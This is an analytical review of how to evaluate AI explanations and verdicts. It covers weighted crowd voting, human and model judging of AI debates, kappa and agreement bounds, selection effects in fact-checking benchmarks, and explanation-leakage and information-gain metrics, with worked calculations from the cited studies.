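B and C accept the verdict and A rejects it, so a majority vote would accept it. A better method is to divide the chance of each vote if the verdict is right by its chance if the verdict is wrong, then multiply the results. The ratios are 0.10/0.80 for A, 0.70/0.40 for B and 0.95/0.90 for C, and their product is 0.23. Starting from even odds, the verdict therefore has only about a 19% chance of being right. A's rejection has a large effect because A rarely rejects right verdicts, while C's acceptance has almost none because C accepts wrong verdicts nearly as often as right ones.

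The calculation multiplies these ratios because Dawid and Skene assumed that judges' errors are independent once the true label is given (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). A shared explanation breaks this assumption. If a persuasive false explanation fools A and B but not C, the first step will probably give the item the wrong label, and the second step will then count C's correct answer as a mistake. If this happens often, C's votes will count for less, even though C is the hardest to fool.

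*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in theory. The method can find the right labels even when most of the crowd are spammers, while majority voting fails in that case. But majority voting is more robust when the method's assumptions are wrong. Kohli's results fit this. On the main dataset, the method was slightly less accurate than majority voting (70.7% against 72.0%), and on the dataset where it helped most, it improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

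### Voting after debates about unfamiliar technology

The experiment by Carro and colleagues is a useful test of voting because the judges had little information except the arguments. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and "mirror" molecules. Each topic had ten specific questions, each with one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The judges were told not to look anything up.

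Carro and colleagues first asked which of two general beliefs about the topic each person held, and kept the groups holding the true and false beliefs roughly equal in size. For example, some participants believed that people had built reliable supersonic aircraft and others believed that nobody had. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

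In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". A reader who remembers Concorde can settle the matter at once, but someone who has never heard of it has only the two models' conflicting claims to go on.

Each person judged one debate or consultancy. The analysis covers 507 people, but the groups in the table add up to 493.

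| Procedure | Size | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
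| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Debate raised this group's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement on their earlier answers (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). But they may still have done no better than guessing, which would have scored 50%. They got 53 of 92 answers right, which gives a 95% interval of 47% to 67% and p ≈ 0.175 in a test against chance.

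Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, and of the 38 who began with the right answer, only four switched to the wrong one. If everyone had tossed a coin after the debate, about 27 of the first group and 19 of the second would have switched, so people weren't simply guessing again.

People in the two groups that later discussed the question also answered straight after the debate, before talking to anyone. If we include them, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Their accuracy after the debate was better than chance, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 64%. The improvement was 10 points, compared with 16 for the 92 people in the debate-only group, which suggests that the debate-only group started unusually low.

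In the debate-only group, people who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, but most of them still chose the wrong statement. Those who began with the true belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. The group that answered a related question after the debate did not score significantly above chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit carried over.

In the consultancies, 16 people moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Final accuracy was about nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the interval for that difference is roughly −6 to 24 points.

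### Did the votes behave as Condorcet predicted?

Carro and colleagues formed panels after people had judged the debates individually, sorting 216 of them into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. These people came from three of the experiments, so they are not directly comparable with the 92 people in the debate-only group.

If three independent judges were each right 57.6% of the time, their majority vote would be right 61.3% of the time. At 58.6%, the accuracy across all three experiments, it would be right 62.8% of the time. The majority was actually right in 45 of 72 groups, or 62.5%, which is close to that prediction. But the sample is too small to show that people's mistakes were independent, because the interval of 51% to 73% also includes 58.6%, the result if the three members of each group had always made the same mistakes.

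When most members of a group had started with the true general belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% when most had started with the false belief. A majority vote among people who share a misconception will usually reflect it, even after they have all read the case against it.

Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting is better, but confidence was somewhat informative in this study. Across the debate and human discussion groups, about 61% of people were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, who made up about a quarter of the total. Dawid and Skene's method would not have helped here, because nobody can estimate a person's error rates from one debate.

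Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In the human groups, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The people who talked to two models, one arguing for each side, became three points more accurate, which wasn't significant, and also became more confident.

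### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges, and debate helped the models less reliably than it helped people. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which wasn't a significant drop. Gemma-3-4b, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Some of the small models' errors came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Three copies of such a model would probably all make the same mistake if they saw the arguments in the same order.

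Carro and colleagues instructed each model on a panel to hold either the true or the false general belief. Most models on half of the panels got the true belief, and most on the other half got the false one, so a panel that simply voted according to its instructions would be right half the time.

| Panel | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
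| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 different judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 different judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

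All the copies were Claude Sonnet 4. The figures are for individual judges in the discussion rows without forced consensus and for the whole panel in the other rows.

Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. The design made an improvement unlikely, because the larger panels split four to three and the smaller ones two to one, and the extra judges were copies with the same planted beliefs. When three copies voted, they were right 95.5% of the time if most had the true belief and 12.1% of the time if most had the false one. The experiment shows that extra copies don't remove a shared bias, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the extra judges knew something new.

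Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with these judges, because they were more confident in answers that fitted their planted belief, whether or not those answers were right. Judges with the false belief were less confident when they gave the right answer than when they gave the wrong one.

Discussion helped when the judges differed from one another. Carro and colleagues built the mixed panels from five models from three companies and gave each judge a demographic persona as well as a belief. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels by six points (p = .006) and lowered that of the seven-copy panels by about three, which wasn't significant. But the two kinds of panel differed in both models and personas, so either could be responsible.

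This result does not necessarily conflict with Kohli's, because Kohli counted votes, while Carro and colleagues tested mixed panels only in discussion. In Kohli's study, choosing models from different companies did not make their mistakes independent, and the three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies. But models that tend to make the same mistakes on their own may still respond differently to an argument.

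Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Nearly all of the drop came from panels where most judges had the true belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, though part of that fall may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong.

Judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion far more often than those in the majority. In the three-copy panels, 25.1% of minority judges and 8.2% of majority judges changed their answers when consensus wasn't required. When it was required, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who were right seemed to change their answers more often than those who were wrong, but the difference wasn't significant in these panels. The pattern reversed in the seven-judge mixed panels, where 11.1% of minority judges who were right abandoned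 the right answer and 27.8% of those who were wrong adopted it.

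## What does agreement with a model judge show?

Researchers who use a language model as a judge often check it by having people judge some of the same items. If people and the model mostly agree, they probably read the arguments in similar ways. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that either is right, because both can make the same mistakes. In the COVID-19 debates, people and a model agreed about ten percentage points more often than expected from their accuracies alone, and half of that excess was shared errors.

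### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, but it compares just two judges, and its chance term comes from how often each judge used each label.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models can back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. A model judge rates how well each quote supports its claim. Two people also labelled 70 of these claim-quote pairs, and a table in the paper compares one person's labels with the judge's.

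| Annotator's label | Judge: fully supported | Judge: partially supported | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Partially supported | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

They agreed on 30 + 26 + 8 = 64 pairs, or 91.4%. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed on

(34 × 30 + 28 × 30 + 8 × 10) / 70² = 39.6%

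of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.858. The kappa between the two people was 0.853, so by this measure the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

But kappa does not measure the direction of disagreements, which the table shows. In all six of its disagreements with one annotator and all eight with the other, the judge gave the less favourable label. When the two annotators disagreed with each other, each was sometimes the stricter one. A judge can therefore match the human level of agreement and still be consistently stricter than the humans.

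Kappa also depends on how evenly the judges use the labels. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), two people and a model judged whether each of 104 explanations reconciled two seemingly contradictory statements. The model agreed with the first person on 80 explanations, and the second person agreed with the first on 79. Yet the model's kappa with the first person was lower, at 0.392 against 0.427. These figures imply that chance agreement with the first person was about 62% for the model and 58% for the second person, so the model probably used the two labels less evenly than the second person did.

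The main limitation of kappa for judging verdicts is that it subtracts only the agreement expected from two judges who ignore the items. Two judges who both have some ability to find the truth will agree more than that, even if they have nothing else in common.

### How much agreement do two accuracies allow?

Suppose a person and a model answer the same true-or-false questions. The person is right on a share a of them, the model on a share b, and both are right on a share x. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, which happens on a share 1 − a − b + x. So

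agreement = 1 − a − b + 2x.

The overlap x can't be larger than the smaller of the two accuracies. If both judges are right more than half the time, it can't be smaller than a + b − 1 either. Agreement must therefore lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. If the two judges' errors are independent, x is simply a × b, and

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

| Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | With independent errors | Highest possible agreement |
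|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 57.6% | 90.4% | 48% | 56% | 67% |

The last row uses the accuracies that Carro and colleagues found for people in the debate-only group and for GPT-5.2 after debates about unfamiliar technology. If both had judged the same debates, they could have agreed on at most 67% of them. Someone who validated GPT-5.2 against these people would have concluded that it was a poor judge, even though most of the disagreements would have been the people's mistakes.

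### People and models in the COVID-19 debates

After the human part of their study, Rahman and colleagues gave the same claims to model judges. Some were ordinary models, and others were told to take on a persona with a participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. The table shows the share of sessions in which the person and the model reached the same final answer.

| Procedure | Model judge | All | Mainstream participants | Sceptical participants |
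|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | No persona | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Consultancy | Persona | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Debate | No persona | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate | Persona | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |

Rahman and colleagues test these figures against 50% and conclude that debate "captures diverse human judgment patterns inherently". But 50% is too low a baseline for the debates. People were right after 70.1% of them, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, so the two would agree on 58.0% of claims even if their errors were independent. The accuracies alone show only that the two gave the same answer on between 39.9% and 99.7% of claims.

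This comparison only works if all three figures cover the same items. The agreement and the human accuracy almost certainly do, because there were 232 debates with mainstream judges and 216 with sceptical ones, and weighting the two groups' agreement by these numbers gives exactly 67.9%. It is less certain that the model's accuracy covers the same items, because the main text reports it separately and without a number of items. It is also unclear from the main text whether the agreement figure is for GPT-4o or for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that also judged without a persona. This hardly matters, because Qwen's accuracy of 70.7% would give an expected agreement of 58.3%.

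If the figures do match, they determine how often each combination of right and wrong occurred.

| | With independent errors | Implied by 67.9% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48.9% | 53.9% |
| Both wrong | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the person right | 21.2% | 16.2% |
| Only the model right | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 84.4% | 79.4% |

The ten-point excess is probably not due to chance. With 448 debates, the 95% interval for agreement is about 64% to 72%, though it should be somewhat wider because the same people and claims appear repeatedly.

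The last row shows that when accuracies stay fixed, *more* agreement makes an agreed answer *less* likely to be right, because each additional shared success must come with an additional shared error. At the lowest possible agreement, the two judges would never be wrong together, so every answer they agreed on would be right. At the highest, an agreed answer would be right only 70% of the time, so a second judge would add nothing. When a model double-checks human judgments, or the reverse, it therefore helps if the pair is accurate but doesn't agree too much.

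### Where the extra agreement could come from

One likely cause is that some claims are harder than others for everyone. Suppose each judge is right on 90% of the claims in an easy half and can only guess on the hard half. Both judges are then 70% accurate overall. They agree on 82% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% of all claims. That is close to the observed 67.9%, even though in this example neither judge has misled the other and no argument has fooled them both.

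Shared difficulty appears in other comparisons of people and models. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), two people and a model judge labelled the same items without seeing each other's answers. All three pairs of labellers disagreed most about the same category, which suggests that it was hard for the model as well as for the people.

Shared knowledge could have a similar effect. GPT-4o was trained on text that people wrote, and the participants had lived through the pandemic and its news coverage. Both could judge some claims correctly before reading any argument, and shared misconceptions might lead both to get some of the same claims wrong.

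The third possible cause, and the most important for informativeness, is that the arguments swayed both judges. A skilful case for a false claim might convince both a person and a model. The experiment can't separate this cause from the other two, but its consultancy sessions offer some evidence. People ended up siding with the consultant in 73% of those sessions. If the model had sided with the same consultant equally often, the two would have agreed at least 61% of the time, even if they had nothing else in common. They agreed only 52.2% of the time, about what independent errors would produce. So when only one adviser argued, there is no sign that the arguments swayed the person and the model in the same direction.

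People and the model probably didn't read the same words, even when they judged the same claim under the same procedure. Judges asked the advisers questions, and the paper's appendix prints separate sample transcripts for people and models. If the consultant also argued for different sides in the two runs, people and the model could both have been highly persuadable without agreeing. A cleaner experiment would give both judges identical transcripts. It would also compare the answers they gave before reading anything, because the arguments can't have caused agreement that already existed.

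A model judge can become more accurate while agreeing less with people. After debates, GPT-4o judges with personas were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't know the persona and 78.5% when they did, clearly more often than GPT-4o without a persona. But their agreement with people was 66.1%, slightly lower than without a persona. Someone choosing a judge by its agreement with these participants would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

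### Agreement without a right answer

People and models can agree closely on questions that have no correct answer. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) set out to rank models by having them debate topics such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels, with GPT-4 picking the winner. Three student volunteers then read 50 debates between the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Their choices matched GPT-4's in 43, 41 and 38 debates, or 81.3% on average.

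This is higher than the agreement in the COVID-19 study, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 can find the truth. GPT-4 was instructed to consider clarity, evidence, rebuttals, consistency, persuasiveness and several other qualities. When Moniri and colleagues asked it for the main reason behind its choices, it cited clarity and coherence most often. A student who valued the same qualities would agree with GPT-4 even if its verdicts were wrong.

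The students may also have shared simpler preferences with GPT-4. The two models debated each of 25 topics twice, swapping places in between. The larger model won both debates on seven topics and the smaller model on none. On the other 18, unless GPT-4 declared ties, the same position won both times, whichever model held it. Each position combined a side of the question with a place in the speaking order, and the model that spoke second also concluded the debate. The students and GPT-4 could have agreed often just because they found the same side more plausible or liked the closing speech.

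*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) makes a similar comparison for persuasiveness. Two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. Much of this gap comes from comparing the model with a majority and each person with one other person, so it doesn't by itself show that the model understands people better than they understand each other. A majority is a steadier target because individual differences partly cancel out. On average, 65.2% of the people judging a pair of arguments were in the majority. That is a better comparison for the model's 72%, though it slightly favors people because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

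The study also includes a fairer test, which compares how often the model and one person each agree with the remaining people. The model agreed with them at least as often as the person did in 84.1% of comparisons, so it seems good at predicting what people in general find persuasive. Such a model could help predict which false explanations will fool people, but those explanations could also fool the model.

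### When people agree with each other but not with the model

In the rumour-verification study by Bilal and colleagues, by contrast, the two annotators agreed with each other much more often than they did with ChatGPT. The models date from 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

| Pair | Is the explanation informative? | Which label does it suggest? |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 82% | 88% |
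| Annotators and ChatGPT (March 2023) | 69% | 68% |
| Annotators and ChatGPT (June 2023) | 64% | 74% |
| Annotators and GPT-4 | 63% | 80% |

Newer models agreed more with the annotators on the label but less on whether an explanation was informative at all. The two versions of ChatGPT tended to call irrelevant explanations informative, while GPT-4 tended to reject useful ones. A model can therefore look like a better or worse substitute for human readers depending on which question researchers ask it.

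In 58 of the 75 cases where the annotator and ChatGPT disagreed about the label, the annotator answered "true" and ChatGPT answered "unverified". One of the claims was that a sixth hostage had escaped during the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. The explanation described a user's comment that, according to Channel 7 news, the hostage-taker was getting agitated because a hostage had escaped. The annotator took the comment as confirmation, and Bilal and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT missed a subtle cue.

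That may well be right about what the comment implies. But a social media user's version of a television report is weak evidence, and "unverified" is a defensible answer for a reader who wants to know whether the escape happened. Bilal and colleagues treat the annotators' agreement as the upper limit for the model. This makes sense if the goal is to imitate how people read explanations, as they needed to do to score thousands of them automatically, but it doesn't make the annotators' label correct. Comparing both sets of labels with the outcome of each rumour could have shown whether ChatGPT's caution was a weakness or a strength.

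### What happens when researchers select unanimous cases

A model's agreement with people usually rises when researchers leave out the items that the people disagree about. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, two people agreed on 79 of the 104 explanations, and the model matched their shared label on 65 of these, or 82.3%. On the other 25, it matched the first person 15 times and the second 10 times. Its agreement with each person over all 104 was therefore lower, at 76.9% and 72.1%. The 82.3% describes the model's performance only on cases that were clear enough for both people to agree.

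Even when two people agree on a label, a model may not match it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to classify how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. On most of the questions, the model matched the people's shared label in 84% to 96% of the cases where two annotators agreed. But on a question with four labels for what happened to the chatbot's original claim, it matched only 44.9%. Merging the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, raised this to 85.2%. So two people can share a distinction that the model doesn't make, even when its kappa is close to the human level (0.52 against 0.54 on this question).

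A stronger kind of selection lies behind a very high figure in Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*. CAAFC is an automated fact-checking system that breaks a claim into parts, retrieves evidence through Google's AI search and checks each part. Kappa was 0.946 between the majority label of three annotators and the label on which three models had agreed. The cases came from a sequence of steps:

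1. Three models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, gave verdicts on claims from existing collections, using the newly retrieved evidence.
2. Eldifrawi and colleagues picked out the claims on which all three models agreed with each other and disagreed with the collection's own label. There were 375 of these among 6,233 claims.
3. The annotators examined 100 of the 375.

In the earlier example of easy and hard claims, one person and one model agreed 66% of the time. If we keep only the claims on which three such models give the same answer, and compare that answer with the majority vote of three such people, agreement rises to 85%. Three-quarters of the remaining claims are easy. Agreement rises even though no person or model has become better at judging, because requiring the models to be unanimous removes most of the hard claims and the majority vote removes many of the people's individual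 errors.

In CAAFC, the annotators also assessed the evidence the models used, so they weren't judging from explanations alone. Most of them found it better than the evidence in the original collections. If the models' evidence was misleading, it could have misled both the models and the annotators.

One of the paper's examples suggests that this is a real danger. The claim, labeled "true" in the collection, was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks are not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. All three models wrongly called it false after reading that the Surgeon General had discouraged people from buying and wearing masks in early 2020 and that officials later reversed this advice. The reversal doesn't change what he said earlier, and Jerome Adams, the Surgeon General at the time, had tweeted the claimed statement almost word for word in February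 2020. In another example, the models seem to have been right to reject a conversation that treated *Dancing the Dream*, a book by Michael Jackson, as a song.

Eldifrawi and colleagues deleted all 375 of these cases from their test data. CAAFC's accuracy then rose from 78.0% to 88% on one collection, from 72.9% to 81% on another and from 87.0% to 91.4% on the third. The deletion explains the whole increase. CAAFC got 390 of the 500 claims in the first collection right. Removing 57 that it got wrong leaves 390 out of 443, which is 88%, and the same calculation reproduces the other two results. Removing the cases was reasonable if the old labels were mistaken, but the annotators checked only 100 of the 375, and their agreement with the models is being used as the gold label.

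### A model judge that weighs both sides

Some systems use a model judge to produce the verdict itself. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, describe one that comes close to the situation of a person who has only the arguments. ART stands for Adaptive Reasoning Trees, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. Larger versions use several on each side, or add arguments about the arguments.
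2. A judge model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1.
3. The judge compares every supporting argument with every opposing one and says which is stronger, or that they are tied.
4. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. It assumes that an argument with score θ₁ beats one with score θ₂ with probability θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂).
5. The system averages each argument's score with its original strength, and uses the results to raise or lower the claim's own starting score. It calls the claim true if the final score is above 0.5.

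With one argument on each side, the last step is simple. Let s be the strength of the supporting argument, o the strength of the opposing one and c the claim's starting score. If s is larger,

final score = c + (s − o)(1 − c).

In one of the paper's examples, the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments have final strengths of 0.7 and 0.4. This formula gives 0.65. The paper prints 0.8, but the claim counts as true with either value.

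Wadhwa and colleagues say that this makes decisions transparent, since anyone can trace a verdict back to the strengths of the arguments. The arithmetic is transparent, but the strengths come from a language model instructed to consider how correct and truthful each argument is, so it can draw on all its background knowledge. The finished tree shows that the judge gave one argument 0.7 and another 0.4, but not whether the stronger argument is true.

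The accuracy figures suggest that the judge's own knowledge helped it more than the arguments did. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B when it answered directly and when it served as the judge in the simplest version of ART.

| Claims | Answering directly | Judging its own arguments | Judging arguments from four smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76.0% | 69.0% | 57.7% to 65.0% |
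| General knowledge | 81.0% | 75.8% | 62.6% to 71.4% |
| Common misconceptions | 81.6% | 79.4% | 67.0% to 78.0% |

ART usually beats the smaller models' direct answers, as Wadhwa and colleagues emphasise. But the judge was always more accurate when it answered the question itself, without using the arguments. Part of the apparent benefit of weighing arguments therefore probably comes from involving a stronger model.

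No people judged claims in the ART study, so we don't know whether a person could reach the right verdict from ART's arguments. The closest human experiment is by Ought (2020), in which participants evaluated trees of arguments about a claim. In the baseline condition, depth zero, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Ought concluded that evaluating arguments piece by piece can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

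### Which conclusions need a gold label

Even without a gold label, disagreement between two judges shows the minimum error rate they must have on average. When they give opposite answers to a true-or-false question, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. People and the model disagreed on 32.1% of the COVID-19 debates, so their average error rate had to be at least 16%. It was actually about 30%. Agreement doesn't show that error rates are low, because two judges who always agree could both be wrong every time.

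Agreement can also support the claim that an explanation makes clear which verdict it favours. If people who haven't seen a model's verdict choose the same label as a model judge more often with the explanation than without it, the explanation is informative about the verdict. That is enough for someone who wants to use a model in place of human readers, as Bilal and colleagues did, provided people also disagree with the model about as often, and in the same ways, as they disagree with each other.

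To show that an explanation helps people find the *correct* label, researchers need the gold label as well. For true-or-false questions they don't need much more than that. If a study reports both judges' accuracies and their agreement on the same items, then

share on which both are wrong = (1 + agreement − a − b) / 2.

In the COVID-19 debates, people and the model were both wrong on 14.0% of the claims, as the earlier table shows. The model was wrong on 30.2% of the claims, so people shared about 46% of its errors. They agreed with about 77% of its correct answers. If these people had been checking the model's verdicts, they would have caught slightly more than half of its errors and wrongly rejected almost a quarter of its correct answers. The formula no longer works with three or more possible labels, because two judges can both be wrong and still disagree, so the study has to report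 the model's errors separately.

Such estimates also require enough model errors. The model was wrong in roughly 135 of the 448 debates, so the 46% estimate has an interval of about 38% to 55%. If a model that is right 90% of the time judges 50 claims, it will make only about five errors, and the agreement rate will depend almost entirely on the claims it got right.

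## How much of the judgment comes from the explanation itself?

People who pick the right label after reading an explanation may have already known the answer, or the wording may have revealed the label without giving a reason for it. To account for this, researchers add a condition with no explanation and separately score explanations that reveal the label. The explanation's measured contribution is then often much smaller than the raw accuracy suggests.

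### One task in four versions

Michael Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas*, includes a crowd experiment with the baseline that the 2020 fact-checking study lacked. The experiment tested explanations from E-BART, a model that reads a claim and some Wikipedia evidence and produces a verdict and a short explanation together. For the claim that the actress Janet Leigh "was incapable of writing", E-BART's explanation was that she wrote four books between 1984 and 2002, including two novels.

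Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged four claims, two true and two false, and ten workers judged each claim. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw E-BART's explanation, a reference explanation from the dataset, or both. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance.

| What workers saw | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of the majority | Alpha |
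|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 70% | 83% | 0.19 |
| Claim and E-BART's explanation | 73% | 90% | 0.24 |
| Claim and reference explanation | 64% | 65% | 0.10 |
| Claim and both explanations | 64% | 71% | 0.10 |

E-BART's explanations raised workers' accuracy from 70% to 73%. Because half of the claims were true, discrimination between true and false claims rose from 40 points to 46. Workers therefore achieved most of that discrimination without an explanation. Some presumably knew the facts, and others may have looked them up, since the thesis mentions no rule against it. E-BART was right on about 87% of true and false claims in its test data, so workers who always adopted the verdict its explanation favoured would probably have done better than 73%.

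With E-BART's explanations, workers mistook false claims for true 93 times, down from 122, but there was no similar fall in how often they mistook true claims for false. Soprano concludes that the explanations made people more sceptical, which is useful if believing a falsehood does more harm than doubting a truth. But some of that change could come from workers being less willing to call any claim true, rather than better at telling true claims from false ones.

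The reference explanations seem to have made workers worse, and voting barely helped. If ten independent workers were each right on 64% of the true claims and 64% of the false ones, their majority vote would be right about 81% of the time, counting ties as half right. The actual majority vote was right 65% of the time. A tendency to answer "true" could explain the gap. Workers who answered "true" to 90% of the true claims and 62% of the false ones would also be right 64% of the time, but the majority vote of ten such workers would accept most of the false claims and be right only about 61% of the time.

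Some of the reference explanations were also poor. One example in the thesis is the claim that Henry III of France took the throne at the age of two. Soprano notes that the reference explanation fails to make clear that the claim is false.

These results are tentative. Soprano calls the figures pilot data. He also replaced some claims for which the two explanations were identical, so the groups may not all have judged the same claims. The thesis reports a significant difference between the last two groups, but individual accuracy was 64% in both, so it is unclear what the test compared.

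### Explanations that give the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that deals with both prior knowledge and giveaway wording. It measures simulatability, or how well a reader can predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. The reader in their study was T5, a language model, and the calculation has four steps:

1. The reader predicts the model's answer from the question alone.
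2. The reader predicts it from the question and the explanation.
3. The reader predicts it from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
4. The researchers work out the average gain from step 1 to step 2 for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then take the plain average of the two gains.

One question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options were passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks the answer, because anyone can pick "exhaustion" without seeing the question.

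Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

| Explanations | Number | Right from the question alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 (72%) | 90 (90%) | +18 points |

The reader is right 90% of the time with the explanations, 18 points more than without them. Explanations that give the answer away raise the reader's accuracy by 25 points, while the others lower it by 10. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of these two effects, (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points.

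Real leakage-adjusted scores can differ from raw accuracy even more. When the task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, the reader was right 98.4% of the time with human-written explanations, but the score was only 4.3 points. With one model's explanations, the reader was right 93.7% of the time and the score was −15.8.

A good explanation can leak, since a good argument that a claim is false will usually let a reader guess "false". The test in step 3 therefore catches sound reasons as well as restated labels. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's own explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on the sentence pairs. Because of the equal weighting, if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. *RORA* (2024), which proposes another measure, points out that the score is undefined when every explanation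 leaks.

Asking people to rate explanations doesn't avoid leakage either. When Hase and colleagues collected 902 sets of ratings from crowdworkers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could identify the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted scores did not correlate well with the ratings.

Three of the researchers also took T5's place as the reader for 600 items. They agreed with T5 on whether the explanation leaked for 468 items (78%), but they agreed on whether it helped, hurt or made no difference for only 351 (59%).

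### Measuring the gain in bits

Accuracy changes only when a reader switches labels. If an explanation moves someone from 60% to 90% confidence in the right label, accuracy stays the same even though the reader has learned something. Conditional V-information includes such changes. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied it to explanations using this definition:

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

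Y is the label, R is the explanation and B is what the reader has already seen. The V in the name is a chosen family of readers, and H is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for the best reader in that family. The choice of family matters because a mathematician can learn from a calculus proof that someone else can't follow. In practice, the readers are language models trained for the task.

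For a single item, the gain is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives the label with the explanation, divided by the probability without it. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9,

gain = log₂(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.585 bits.

If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the gain is −1 bit. Averaging over many items gives the score for a set of explanations.

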